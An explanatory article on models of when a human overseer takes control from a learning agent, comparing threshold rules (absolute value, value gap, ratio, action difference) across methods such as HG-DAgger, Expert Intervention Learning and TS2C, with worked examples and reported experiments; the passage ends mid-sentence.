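# Modelling a human overseer's decision to take control as a thresholded value judgment

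## The setting: a person who watches an agent and may take control

Many autonomous machines operate while a person watches, ready to take control. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, a technician stands beside a robot arm, and an office worker watches a program click through a website. The person is the *overseer*, the machine or program is the *agent*, and a *takeover* occurs when the overseer takes control. In one family of models in robotics and machine learning, a takeover is a judgment about value. The overseer takes control when the agent's action looks worse than they will tolerate, and otherwise leaves the agent alone. If that is right, a log of takeovers is a partial record of what the overseer values, and engineers can train the agent on it. The vocabulary of these models comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent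 learns from numerical feedback on what it does.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning divides behaviour into time steps. At each step, the agent picks an *action* based on its *state*, the information about its situation that its choice can depend on. Its *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a single number. For a robot in a corridor, the state might consist of position, heading and speed, and the actions might be steering commands. The designer might set a reward of +1 for every metre of progress and a large negative reward for hitting a wall.

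The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma\,r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r_1 is the reward on the next step, r_2 the reward on the step after that, and so on. The *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward two steps later counts as 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

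Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the *action value* of an action *a* in a state *s* as the expected return if the agent takes *a* now and follows a given policy from then on. The action value differs from the reward for a single step. A robot that veers gently towards a wall five metres away earns the same reward this second as one that keeps to the centre line, but its action has a lower value because the robot is more likely to hit the wall.

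In models of takeovers, Q(s,a) stands for the overseer's own estimate of this quantity, and higher is better. The models assume only that the overseer has some sense of how well things will go from here, not that they add up discounted rewards. The quantity also depends on what the agent does after the current action, which the overseer has to guess. An overseer who expects the robot to correct itself in a moment will rate a slight drift higher than one who expects the drift to continue.

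### The supervised loop

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop that robotics groups still use. The agent was a set of neural networks that steered a real car along a two-lane road, past parked cars that existed only in simulation. The overseer was a driver with a second steering wheel and pedals, and a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle. The networks drove until the overseer saw the car enter a region that looked unsafe. The overseer then took sole control by turning the wheel, returned the car to a safe position, and pressed a button to hand control back.

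Robot arms now learn in much the same way. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds down a button to pause the policy, then moves the arm by hand or with a six-axis input device. When the operator lets go, the software adds the correction to the training data.

For a formal statement, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write the overseer as a pair of functions. The first, *g*, takes the recent history of states and actions and gives the probability that the overseer is in control at this step. The second, π_h, gives the action the overseer would then choose. With π_θ for the agent's own policy, the behaviour that results is a mixture:

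$$\pi' = g\,\pi_h + (1-g)\,\pi_\theta$$

A *takeover rule* is a particular choice of *g*, a claim about when this person steps in.

People also watch software agents and take control from them. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause, override and resume. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong element, got stuck in a loop, ignored a condition such as a price limit, or met something it could not handle, such as a captcha. Some stopped it before anything had gone wrong because they had seen it fail at the same task. One group of users stepped in rarely and late and then tended to finish the task themselves, while another made short, early corrections and consistently returned control to the agent.

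A user who takes over at a captcha is judging what the agent will be able to do next, rather than the action in front of them. An action value can account for that judgment because it includes later consequences. It accounts less easily for the users who asked for toothpaste and realized they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. Their takeovers provided information missing from their instructions, which is one reason to study takeovers, but the standard they were applying became clear to them only during the task.

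### Stops and vetoes

A takeover usually has two parts, an interruption and a correction. An *emergency stop* is only an interruption. The overseer presses a button to end the run and doesn't show the agent what it should have done, so a designer learns only that the behaviour should not continue. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, focus on emergency stops as the simplest kind of supervision to deploy.

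A veto stops an action before it runs. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari video games for four and a half hours, with the games slowed down. The person saw each action the agent proposed. If it was catastrophic, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic only if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. This standard deliberately let clumsy play through. An overseer who applies it tolerates far more than a driver who wants a comfortable ride, and a model of the overseer has to allow for that difference.

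Vetoes also differ in what consent means. When a program asks permission for each action, yes is the quick answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suspects that many people approve the prompts by reflex, and a reflexive approval is poor evidence that anyone judged the action acceptable. Takeover logs have the same problem, since a step without a takeover may mean that the overseer was content or that they were looking elsewhere.

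Some systems fall between a takeover and a veto. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes one that uses an extended-reality display to project a preview of the robot's proposed motion into the real workspace. The operator can take control, as in any takeover, but decides from this forecast and so can act before an error happens.

### What HG-DAgger keeps and what it throws away

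Kelly and colleagues wanted better training data, and a model of the overseer was at most a by-product. The simplest way to train a driving policy is behavioural cloning, which means recording an expert and fitting a policy that copies the expert's actions. Such a policy tends to fail once a small error takes it into situations the expert never entered. In an earlier algorithm, DAgger, the learner influences where the car goes, and the expert supplies the right action for the states it reaches. At every step, a weighted random choice determines whether the car carries out the expert's action or the learner's. Kelly and colleagues argued that this suits human experts badly, because the car responds to them only some of the time and the controls seem to lag.

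HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) replaces the coin toss with the overseer's decision. The overseer has in mind a *permitted set* of states they regard as safe. The gate *g* is 1 when the current state is outside that set and 0 otherwise. The algorithm records the overseer's actions and adds them to the training data only while *g* = 1.

Kelly and colleagues started HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioural cloning from the same policy, trained on 10,000 expert actions, and refined it with each method over five further rounds of about 2,000 actions each. On the test car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and six departures. The drives were few, and Kelly and colleagues treat these results only as a sign of promise.

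But the training data leave out most of what the overseer did. If the driver corrects the networks for thirty seconds of a ten-minute drive, the algorithm keeps only those thirty seconds. It discards the nine and a half minutes in which the driver watched the car and repeatedly let it carry on. In the web data on which Guo and colleagues trained their predictors, steps without an intervention outnumber steps with one by about seven to one. A policy trained only on corrections also learns how to come back from the edge of the road, but not necessarily to keep away from it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a method that uses both kinds of step.

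Kelly and colleagues used the timing of takeovers to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty. Each time the driver took over, they logged how much the networks disagreed with one another, a measure of that uncertainty, and they set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times less often per metre when it started from states below the threshold than from states above it, so the timing of takeovers carried information about where the policy was dangerous. However, the threshold applies to the networks' uncertainty and doesn't directly measure how good or bad the driver thought the situation was.

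Later systems also train on the steps that earlier ones discarded, so their designers had to decide how to interpret those steps. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a robot on both human-gated takeovers and fully autonomous runs. It labels each run by its outcome, so the credit for an untouched step depends on how the task ended, regardless of what the overseer thought at the time. According to the history in *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system named Sirius treats takeovers as evidence of human trust as well as corrections, and weights its training data accordingly. Learning from the overseer's inaction itself requires a hypothesis about when that overseer would have acted.

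### A threshold on value

The simplest such hypothesis fits on one line. The overseer takes over when

$$Q(s,a) < B$$

and lets the agent continue otherwise. B is the *tolerance threshold*, the lowest action value that the overseer will let pass. A supervised step at which the overseer could have taken over and did not is an *uninterrupted step*, and under this rule it is evidence that the action was worth at least B.

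For example, a robot drives down a corridor while an overseer holds a joystick. In a wide stretch, the overseer's threshold is B = 5, and they value the robot's three options as follows.

| Robot's action | Action value | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Steer to the centre | 10 | Lets it pass |
| Hold straight | 8 | Lets it pass |
| Drift to the wall | 3 | Takes over |

The overseer would prefer the robot to steer to the centre, but they don't intervene when it holds straight, because they value that action at 8 and their threshold is 5. A training method would misread this if it assumed that every uninterrupted step matched the overseer's own choice, or if it expected a takeover whenever the robot did anything else. The threshold is a property of the overseer, not of the robot or the corridor. A stricter overseer with the same values but B = 9 would take over from a robot that held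 straight.

Real overseers may not work like this. The first doubt is about what they compare with the threshold. It could be the value of the action, as in the formula, or the *value gap*, which is how much worse the action is than the one they would have chosen (2 for holding straight and 7 for the drift). Or they may not judge single actions at all. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they tended to step in when its progress had stalled for a while. The value of the current action hardly distinguished those moments from others.

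The formula is also implausibly exact. Under it, the overseer always takes over at a value of 4.9 and never at 5.1, but a person's attention wanders, and the same drift can look worse on one run than on the next. A noisy rule makes a takeover more likely, but not certain, as the value falls. The modeller then has to specify how noisy the judgment is.

An overseer also takes time to react. Suppose the robot drifts and the overseer decides to act, but by the time the joystick moves, the robot has begun to steer back to the centre. The log now shows a takeover during an action worth 10. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit settings in which people cannot spot danger and react quickly, and Saunders and colleagues needed to slow their games down. Where people cannot react quickly and the task cannot be slowed, a model must estimate how late the takeover comes.

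Even an overseer with instant reactions may interrupt an action that did not cause the problem. Saunders and colleagues point out that a Pong player about to lose a point often cannot save it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. They avoided this problem by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could still avert at the last moment. A robot that entered the corridor too fast may have no good steering command left by the time the overseer grabs the joystick, and the model must then infer which of the robot's earlier actions caused the problem.

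## The deterministic threshold: takeovers and uninterrupted steps as inequalities

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) treats the rule Q(s,a) < B as exact. It turns each supervised step into an inequality on a score that the agent learns, and trains the score to fit these inequalities. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented the method in a 2020 robotics conference paper, *Learning from Interventions*. The journal version by Spencer and colleagues adds proofs, a counterexample against HG-DAgger and a test with an inconsistent overseer.

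Spencer and colleagues try to learn only the boundary between actions the overseer will and won't tolerate. To learn the best action in every state, an agent would have to consult the expert in every state, and a person supervising a car often doesn't care which of several acceptable lines it takes.

### The interaction model

The overseer regards a set of state-action pairs, the *good-enough region* G, as acceptable. The overseer doesn't intervene while the agent stays inside G, but takes over as soon as it leaves and brings it back.

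A run with a takeover mixes the agent's driving with the overseer's, so EIL splits it at that point. The agent's part ends there, as if the episode were over, and the correction becomes a separate trajectory. EIL then looks for a policy π that does well on both parts:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{(s,\pi(s))\notin G\}\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^I_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi_E(s)\}\big]$$

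The first term is the share of the agent's own steps that fall outside G. The second, weighted by λ, is the share of states along the overseer's corrections in which the agent would have acted differently from the expert policy π_E. Here d_π is the distribution of states the agent reaches under π, and d_π^I is the distribution of states the overseer passes through after taking over.

### From a run to inequalities

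Suppose a robot drives 60 steps down a corridor, and the overseer then takes over and steers for 20. The trouble probably began before the takeover, so EIL labels the robot's last few steps *bad*. Spencer and colleagues used a pre-takeover window of 15 steps on their test car. With that window, the robot's first 45 steps are *good enough*, its last 15 are *bad*, and the overseer's 20 are *corrective*.

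Each class puts a different constraint on the learned score. Spencer and colleagues use costs, so a high score is bad. The constraints below, and the penalties for breaking them, reverse the signs so that a higher score is better.

| Class of step | Inequality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s,a) ≥ B | max(0, B − Q(s,a)) |
| Bad | Q(s,a) < B | max(0, Q(s,a) − B) |
| Corrective | Q(s,a) > Q(s,a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)) |

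The agent always takes the action with the highest score, so the corrective inequality leads it to choose the overseer's action. The inequality doesn't require that action to score above B. The first moments of a recovery may still be undesirable, since even the best available action can be poor if the robot is already skidding. A designer can label those steps bad as well as corrective.

Although Spencer and colleagues write the score as Q, it need not be a true action value. In reinforcement learning, an action's value must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, a condition called Bellman consistency. EIL receives no rewards, so it cannot require the score to meet this condition. In the corridor example, the overseer valued steering to the centre at 10, holding straight at 8 and drifting at 3, with B = 5. Scores of 6, 5.5 and 4 would satisfy the same inequalities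 and lead the robot to the same choice. A designer can use any differentiable function as the score, including a neural network.

The value of B in training is arbitrary too. Subtracting 5 from the three values and from the threshold gives 5, 3 and −2 with B = 0, and every label and choice stays the same. Spencer and colleagues set B = 0 because their score includes a constant term that training can shift to absorb any B. The overseer's own threshold does matter, because it determines which steps end up in which class, so a stricter overseer gives the robot different data.

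### The losses, with an example

EIL uses the penalties in the table, known as *hinge losses*, which grow with the size of the violation. Simply counting violated inequalities would give a function that jumps as the score changes, making it hard to minimize.

In this example, B = 0 and λ = 1, and the robot's current score is 1 for steering to the centre, −1 for holding straight and 2 for drifting. The data contain one step of each class from the same stretch of corridor. On one run the overseer let the robot hold straight, and on another the overseer took over when it drifted and then steered to the centre.

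- Holding straight should score at least 0 but scores −1, for a loss of 1.
- Drifting should score below 0 but scores 2, for a loss of 2.
- Steering to the centre should beat both alternatives. It beats holding straight but falls short of drifting by 1, for a loss of 1.

The total loss is 4, and training reduces it by lowering the score for drifting and raising the other two. The loss is zero when the scores equal the overseer's shifted values, 5, 3 and −2.

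A score of 0 for everything also incurs no penalty. The hinge penalizes a step only if its score lies on the wrong side of B, so a score exactly at B incurs no penalty under any label. The published losses have no margin to rule this out. The usual remedy in machine learning is to add one, for example by requiring good steps to score at least 1 above B, bad steps at least 1 below it, and the overseer's action at least 1 above the alternatives.

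### The reduction to online learning

Even with convex losses, training is awkward because the score determines where the robot goes, and therefore what data it encounters. Standard supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Here, a robot that learns to stay off the left wall may start to hit the right one, where it has no data.

Spencer and colleagues handle this the way DAgger does, by treating training as a repeated game. In round *i*, the robot drives with parameters θ_i, and the steps it generates define a loss function ℓ_i. For the next round, EIL uses the parameters that would have done best on all rounds so far, a strategy called *follow the leader*. In practice, EIL adds the new steps to one growing dataset and retrains on all of it.

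The average *regret* after N rounds is the gap between the losses the robot incurred and those of the best single setting in hindsight:

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta_i) - \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta)$$

The second term, ε_N, is the average loss of that best setting. By the theorem, at least one of the N learners has an expected loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the steps it visits itself. This is because the lowest loss among the learners can't exceed their average loss, which equals ε_N + γ_N by the definition of regret. For example, if three rounds have losses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, the average is 0.35. If the best fixed setting would have averaged 0.2, the regret is 0.15, and at least one learner must have a loss of at most 0.35. The third learner's loss of 0.15 is well below that bound.

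The guarantee becomes useful when regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds, leaving only ε_N. Spencer and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 1/N for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere. Hinge losses are made of straight pieces, so they are strongly convex only if the designer adds a curved penalty, such as one on the squared weights. With B = 0 and no margin, that penalty would make the flat score the unique optimum, so a meaningful guarantee also needs the margin. The argument also requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which holds when the score is linear in them but not when the score is a neural network.

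Because the theorem holds for any loss, Spencer and colleagues also apply it to parts of their own loss. With only the losses for good and bad steps, the guarantee holds even if the overseer provides nothing but emergency stops. With only the corrective loss, as in HG-DAgger, the guarantee covers how well the agent imitates recoveries but not how often it needs to recover. EIL uses both kinds of loss, and the guarantee covers their weighted sum.

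### A perfect imitator that always needs rescuing

The journal version includes a small decision problem in which learning from corrections alone fails. In state s0, the agent can go left or right. Going left leads to s1, which the overseer doesn't tolerate, so the overseer always takes over there and demonstrates left. Going right never leads to a takeover. Spencer and colleagues count one penalty for each bad step and one for each corrective action the agent would get wrong.

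| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Bad steps | Copying errors | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 | Every run |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 | Every run |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | Never |

HG-DAgger minimizes only the copying errors, and three of the four policies have none. One of them goes left in both states. It reproduces the overseer's correction perfectly, but the overseer still has to take over on every run. The corrections start in s1, after the mistake, so they contain no information about what to do in s0.

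Spencer and colleagues conclude that EIL will learn to go right. It would if it minimized the number of bad steps, but the hinge losses instead measure whether the agent scores its steps correctly. Suppose the agent has only ever gone left from s0, and it scores left at −2 and the untried right at −3. It has correctly scored left as bad, so its loss there is zero, but it still goes left because −2 is the higher score.

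This gap also weakens the guarantee for emergency stops. A low loss means that the agent seldom misjudges the steps it takes. This limits takeovers only if the agent always has some action that it scores above B. It then chooses such an action, and the overseer tolerates it if the score is right. An overseer who never demonstrates anything can't ensure that the agent finds such an action. In practice, a score built on shared features can generalize from one action to another, and Spencer and colleagues gave every method in their experiments one full demonstration. In the two-choice problem, a demonstration that started in s0 would have shown HG-DAgger the right turn too.

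### Experiments on a small car

The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car that used a laser scanner to locate itself on a map made in advance. It had to follow a rough reference path, which could have sharp turns or run through obstacles. At each step, the car chose one of 64 manoeuvres, each planned 15 steps (about three metres) ahead, carried out the first step and then chose again. Its score was a weighted sum of a constant and four features: boundary violations, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance from the reference path.

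The planning horizon also explains the 15-step window. The car usually planned its way towards a bad state for 15 steps before reaching it, which was much longer than the expert's reaction time.

Spencer and colleagues trained each method separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. All methods started from the same poor weights, and each round added a run of 50 to 70 steps. EIL had the lowest error in both settings, whether counting all samples or only the expert's. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same total number of samples but used fewer from the expert. The simulated overseer was a program with hand-tuned weights and an exact threshold, so it followed the threshold rule by construction, and these results show what EIL can do when its model of the overseer is correct.

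On the real car, a human expert supervised the right turn and was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collision risk and jerky steering. The table gives the number of samples used before the policy consistently avoided collisions. The values for jerkiness (how fast the steering angle changes) and mean distance to obstacles are for the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

| Method | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Distance to obstacles (m) |
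|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after the equivalent of eight full runs, while EIL needed sixteen. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved and was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger training mostly on abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL also reinforces the smooth driving that the overseer did not interrupt. Behavioural cloning drove most smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions, so jerkiness is informative only when considered alongside collisions.

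Two reviewers questioned this comparison in the reviews that the conference published with the paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues. One thought it unfair to HG-DAgger, which had used half as many samples. However, the jerkiness figures for both methods come from the end of the 24 rounds, and the smaller count only records when the collisions stopped. The other reviewer suggested that EIL took longer because it was also learning to drive smoothly, a goal that HG-DAgger's corrections didn't demonstrate. That explanation fits the table and supports the idea that uninterrupted steps carry information about the overseer's preferences. Still, the evidence comes from one corner and one carefully instructed expert.

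### How strict should a teacher be?

Spencer and colleagues used a simulated overseer, so they could vary its strictness directly. They compared five thresholds after 200 time steps of training, and the car learned best with an intermediate one. A very strict overseer hardly lets the car drive, so the car sees few of the states that its own mistakes would lead to. In the extreme case, the overseer always has control, and EIL becomes behavioural cloning. A very lax overseer almost never intervenes, so the car gets hardly any corrections or labels for bad steps.

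Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, derive a similar trade-off. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes control when the value gap exceeds a tolerance *p*, so a larger *p* means a laxer teacher. For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound how far the learner's expected total reward J(π) can fall below the expert's, J(π*):

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le pH + \delta\,\epsilon_b H^2$$

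Here δ is the share of steps on which the gap exceeds *p*, and ε_b is the learner's error rate on the expert-controlled steps it trains on. The first term is the performance lost by letting small mistakes pass, and the second is the performance lost to imperfect imitation. The second term grows with the square of the task's length because one error can lead to others.

Suppose that H = 100 and ε_b = 0.01. If the tolerance *p* is 0, the expert always has control, δ is 1, and the bound is 100, the largest possible loss of reward. If a tolerance of 0.05 cuts δ to 0.1, the bound falls to 5 + 10 = 15. If a tolerance of 0.5 cuts δ to 0.01, the bound rises again to 50 + 1 = 51. A small tolerance lowers the bound substantially when large gaps are rare, because it removes most of the takeovers.

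Liu and colleagues set *p* to make the two terms roughly equal and recalculate it during training. In a driving simulator, *p* fell as the learner improved, meaning the best teacher became stricter. The fixed threshold in Spencer and colleagues' experiment can't capture this change. An overseer who grows more trusting as the agent improves would instead become less strict.

When Liu and colleagues replaced their trained driving policy with a human expert, every method got worse. Behavioural cloning lost 75% of its performance, and the human-gated HG-DAgger did only slightly better. AdapMen, which computes the moment of takeover from a formula, did best and used fewer expert actions than HG-DAgger. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are unreliable at deciding when to teach. This conclusion concerns people as teachers, and a badly timed takeover could still reveal what the person disliked,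 but it casts doubt on any method that treats the timing as exact.

### What the rule demands of the overseer

The deterministic rule assumes that the overseer judges each action instantly, applies the same standard every time and never stops paying attention. If any of these assumptions fails, some steps get the wrong label.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested EIL with human experts who often took over late, either because they didn't react in time or because they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. EIL may count the steps during that wait as approved. On a simulated four-lane highway, the EIL policy crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The EIL policy also drove faster than any other method's. Zhu and colleagues blame labels that marked dangerous driving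 as acceptable.

The result did not hold in every task. At a simulated roundabout, EIL failed less often than HG-DAgger (30% of runs against 36%), and at an intersection the two were nearly level (44% and 45%). With a simulated humanoid robot and a delayed artificial expert, EIL was clearly worse again, earning an average reward of 2,433 against 3,344. Late takeovers can therefore turn EIL's use of uninterrupted steps from an advantage into a serious disadvantage, though not always. They affect HG-DAgger less because it discards those steps.

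Consistency is just as hard to guarantee. One of the conference reviewers doubted that people would take over "as soon as" an agent left the good-enough region, partly because the region changes over time. A driver may accept a clumsy turn from a car that has just begun to learn and reject the same turn a week later. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite earlier research in which drivers repeatedly corrected their car's speed in a few curves on their commute but not in similar ones. They designed a system that learns a driver's preferred speeds. It uses EIL's distinction between good and bad states but not EIL's learning method, because they didn't expect ordinary drivers to intervene consistently. The system adjusts the speed at each location separately, so it doesn't need one standard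 for all curves.

Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent overseer in a simulated racing game. The overseer was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then plateaued, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to the erratic scores. This explanation may be incomplete, because the learner used the overseer network's internal features and could in principle have reproduced its scores exactly. Labels that recorded only whether each step fell below the threshold would therefore have had an exact solution. Some of the contradictions in the labels may have come from the pre-takeover window, which labels steps bad even though the overseer let them pass.

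### One contradictory label

Suppose an overseer lets a robot hold straight in some state on Monday, then takes over on Tuesday when the robot takes the same action in the same state. Under the deterministic rule with a fixed Q and B, the first label requires Q(s,a) ≥ B and the second requires Q(s,a) < B. No score satisfies both, however flexible the function and however much other data the robot has.

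The same contradiction can arise between different states if their features are identical. Two curves with identical features get identical scores, so the inequalities conflict if a driver accepts the car's speed in one and brakes in the other. Corrections can also conflict with each other. As a reviewer pointed out, if an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the corrections require each action to score higher than the other, although both are fine.

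Training can still continue, because minimising the hinge losses produces a compromise, though a crude one. Suppose B = 0, the margin is 1, and the overseer let an action pass nine times and took over once. A score of 1 gives zero loss on the nine good labels and a loss of 2 on the bad one, which is the lowest possible total. If the overseer let the action pass six times and took over four times, the best score is still 1, with a total loss of 8. The majority label determines the score, so an action the overseer almost always accepts gets the same score as one they reject 40% of the time.

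Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, object that methods like EIL constrain the scores without modelling why the expert chooses not to intervene. Their alternative predicts the probability of a takeover, so it can distinguish an overseer who steps in one time in ten from one who steps in four times in ten.

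## What the overseer compares with the threshold

Suppose an overseer stops one action worth 3 and lets another action worth 3 pass. Under the rule Q(s,a) < B, with a fixed B, these decisions contradict each other. Yet the overseer may have been consistent, if they could have done much better in the first case but not in the second. The rule doesn't account for how well the overseer could have done. Other models keep a threshold but compare something else with it, such as how much value is lost by taking the agent's action instead of a better one, or how far the agent's action is from what the overseer would have done.

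### Four rules in one corridor

In this table, *a* is the agent's action and *a_h* is the action the overseer would choose.

| Rule | The overseer takes over when |
|---|---|
| Absolute value | Q(s,a) < B |
| Value gap | Q(s,a_h) − Q(s,a) > δ |
| Value ratio | Q(s,a) < α · Q(s,a_h) |
| Action difference | the distance between a and a_h exceeds d |

Spencer and colleagues use the absolute rule. AdapMen and the default simulated overseer of Pronovost and colleagues use the value gap. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) define the simulated overseer in *RLIF* by a value gap but report that a ratio with α around 0.97 worked well in practice. In the same experiments, the overseer for the DAgger baseline stepped in when the two actions differed by more than a set amount.

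The corridor now has a narrow stretch, where steering to the centre is worth 4, holding straight 3 and drifting 1. The overseer would steer to the centre everywhere. Suppose steering to the centre means turning 5 degrees left and drifting means turning 5 degrees right.

| Stretch and action | Value | Absolute (B = 5) | Gap (δ = 1) | Ratio (α = 0.97) | Difference (d = 7°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
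| Wide, to the centre | 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wide, straight | 8 | Pass | Takeover | Takeover | Pass |
| Wide, drift | 3 | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover |
| Narrow, to the centre | 4 | Takeover | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Narrow, straight | 3 | Takeover | Pass | Takeover | Pass |
| Narrow, drift | 1 | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover |

Under the absolute rule, the overseer takes over in the narrow stretch whatever the robot does, even if it steers as they would, because the state itself is bad. Under the gap rule, the overseer stops only the drift there, because holding straight is exactly 1 point worse than the best action, which is within the tolerance. In the wide stretch, the gap rule also has them stop the robot from holding straight, which the absolute rule permits. The gap doesn't change when something affects all actions equally, so an overseer who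 used it would behave as before if a wet floor made every action in the corridor 3 points worse.

With a ratio, the tolerance grows with the values, so a designer need not choose a new δ for each task. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that when the only reward comes at the goal, an action's value is proportional to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the goal, so the ratio of two actions' values measures the steps lost by taking the worse one. With γ = 0.99, a ratio of 0.97 corresponds to a delay of about three steps, however far away the goal is. With a reward of 1, the same delay produces a value gap of about 0.03 near the goal but only 0.004 from 200 steps away, so an overseer with a fixed gap would tolerate much longer delays far from the goal.

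But the ratio makes sense only if the values have a meaningful zero. Subtracting 5 from every value in the wide stretch changes nothing under the gap rule, but it lowers holding straight from 80% of the best value to 60%. With α = 0.7, the overseer would then take over where they previously would not have. Negative values cause a worse problem. If the overseer's own choice is worth −10, the agent's choice must be worth at least 0.97 × −10 = −9.7, so the overseer would interrupt an agent that did exactly what they wanted.

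Comparing actions requires no value estimate, but it ignores the stakes. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The robot's movement can be the same in both cases, and so can the movement the person would prefer, so the difference between the two actions stays the same and only the gap in their values changes. Their model uses a value gap, but calculates it with the action the overseer expects from the robot instead of the one it takes.

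### Comparing values or comparing actions

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared takeover decisions based on a value gap with ones based on comparing actions, mainly in a driving simulator. Their method is called TS2C. The overseer was a "teacher" policy, not a person, and most of the teachers were snapshots from different stages of one training run, so some drove badly. The simulator rewarded speed, distance covered and reaching the destination, and recorded a cost whenever the car crashed or left its lane.

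Let π_t be the teacher's policy and π_s the student's. The action rule takes the log-probability that π_s gives to each action the teacher might choose and averages these figures, weighted by how likely the teacher is to choose each action. The teacher takes over if the average falls below a threshold ε, which means that the student would be unlikely to do what the teacher would do. An earlier method, EGPO, from *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), reverses the comparison, and the expert takes over when they would be unlikely to choose the student's action. Under the value rule, the teacher takes over when

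$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s(\cdot\mid s)}[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)] > \varepsilon$$

Here V^{π_t}(s) is the average value of the teacher's own choice. The working version of TS2C estimates these values with ten neural networks, and the teacher also takes over when their estimates for the student's action differ too much.

Xue and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The student wants to overtake, but the cautious teacher would keep following. Under the action rule, the teacher takes over every time the student pulls out, so the car never gets past. Under the value rule, the teacher lets the student pull out as long as the expected return is good enough.

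Xue and colleagues say the student can overtake because overtaking brings a higher return, but Q^{π_t} assumes that the teacher drives after the current step. A teacher that never overtakes would drop back behind the slow vehicle, so its value function assigns little value to finishing the manoeuvre. The student may avoid a takeover because each step of the manoeuvre lowers the teacher's value estimate only slightly.

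Takeovers under the value rule fell quickly once the student began to drive, while under EGPO they stayed frequent. This comparison is weakened by the fact that Xue and colleagues chose TS2C's thresholds to keep the average takeover rate below 5%. The students' performance is better evidence. TS2C students reached a similar level under strong, medium and weak teachers, and surpassed the imperfect teachers. EGPO students did much worse under the medium and weak teachers. When Xue and colleagues replaced TS2C's value rule with the action rule and changed nothing else, the method performed poorly, which suggests that the choice of rule explains the difference.

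EGPO did best on one task, balancing a pendulum. The action in that task is a single number and the teacher's choice is already close to the best one, so staying near the teacher sacrifices little performance. EGPO did very badly with a teacher whose choices were less random. Such a teacher assigns a low probability to almost any action but its own, so it interrupts harmless deviations. Interventions under the action rule therefore depend on the overseer's consistency as well as the agent's mistakes.

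The theory explains why a weak teacher matters less under the value rule. Let J(π_b) be the expected return when teacher and student share control, J(π_t) the return of the teacher alone, and β a takeover rate that gives more weight to states where the two policies differ more. Xue and colleagues prove that

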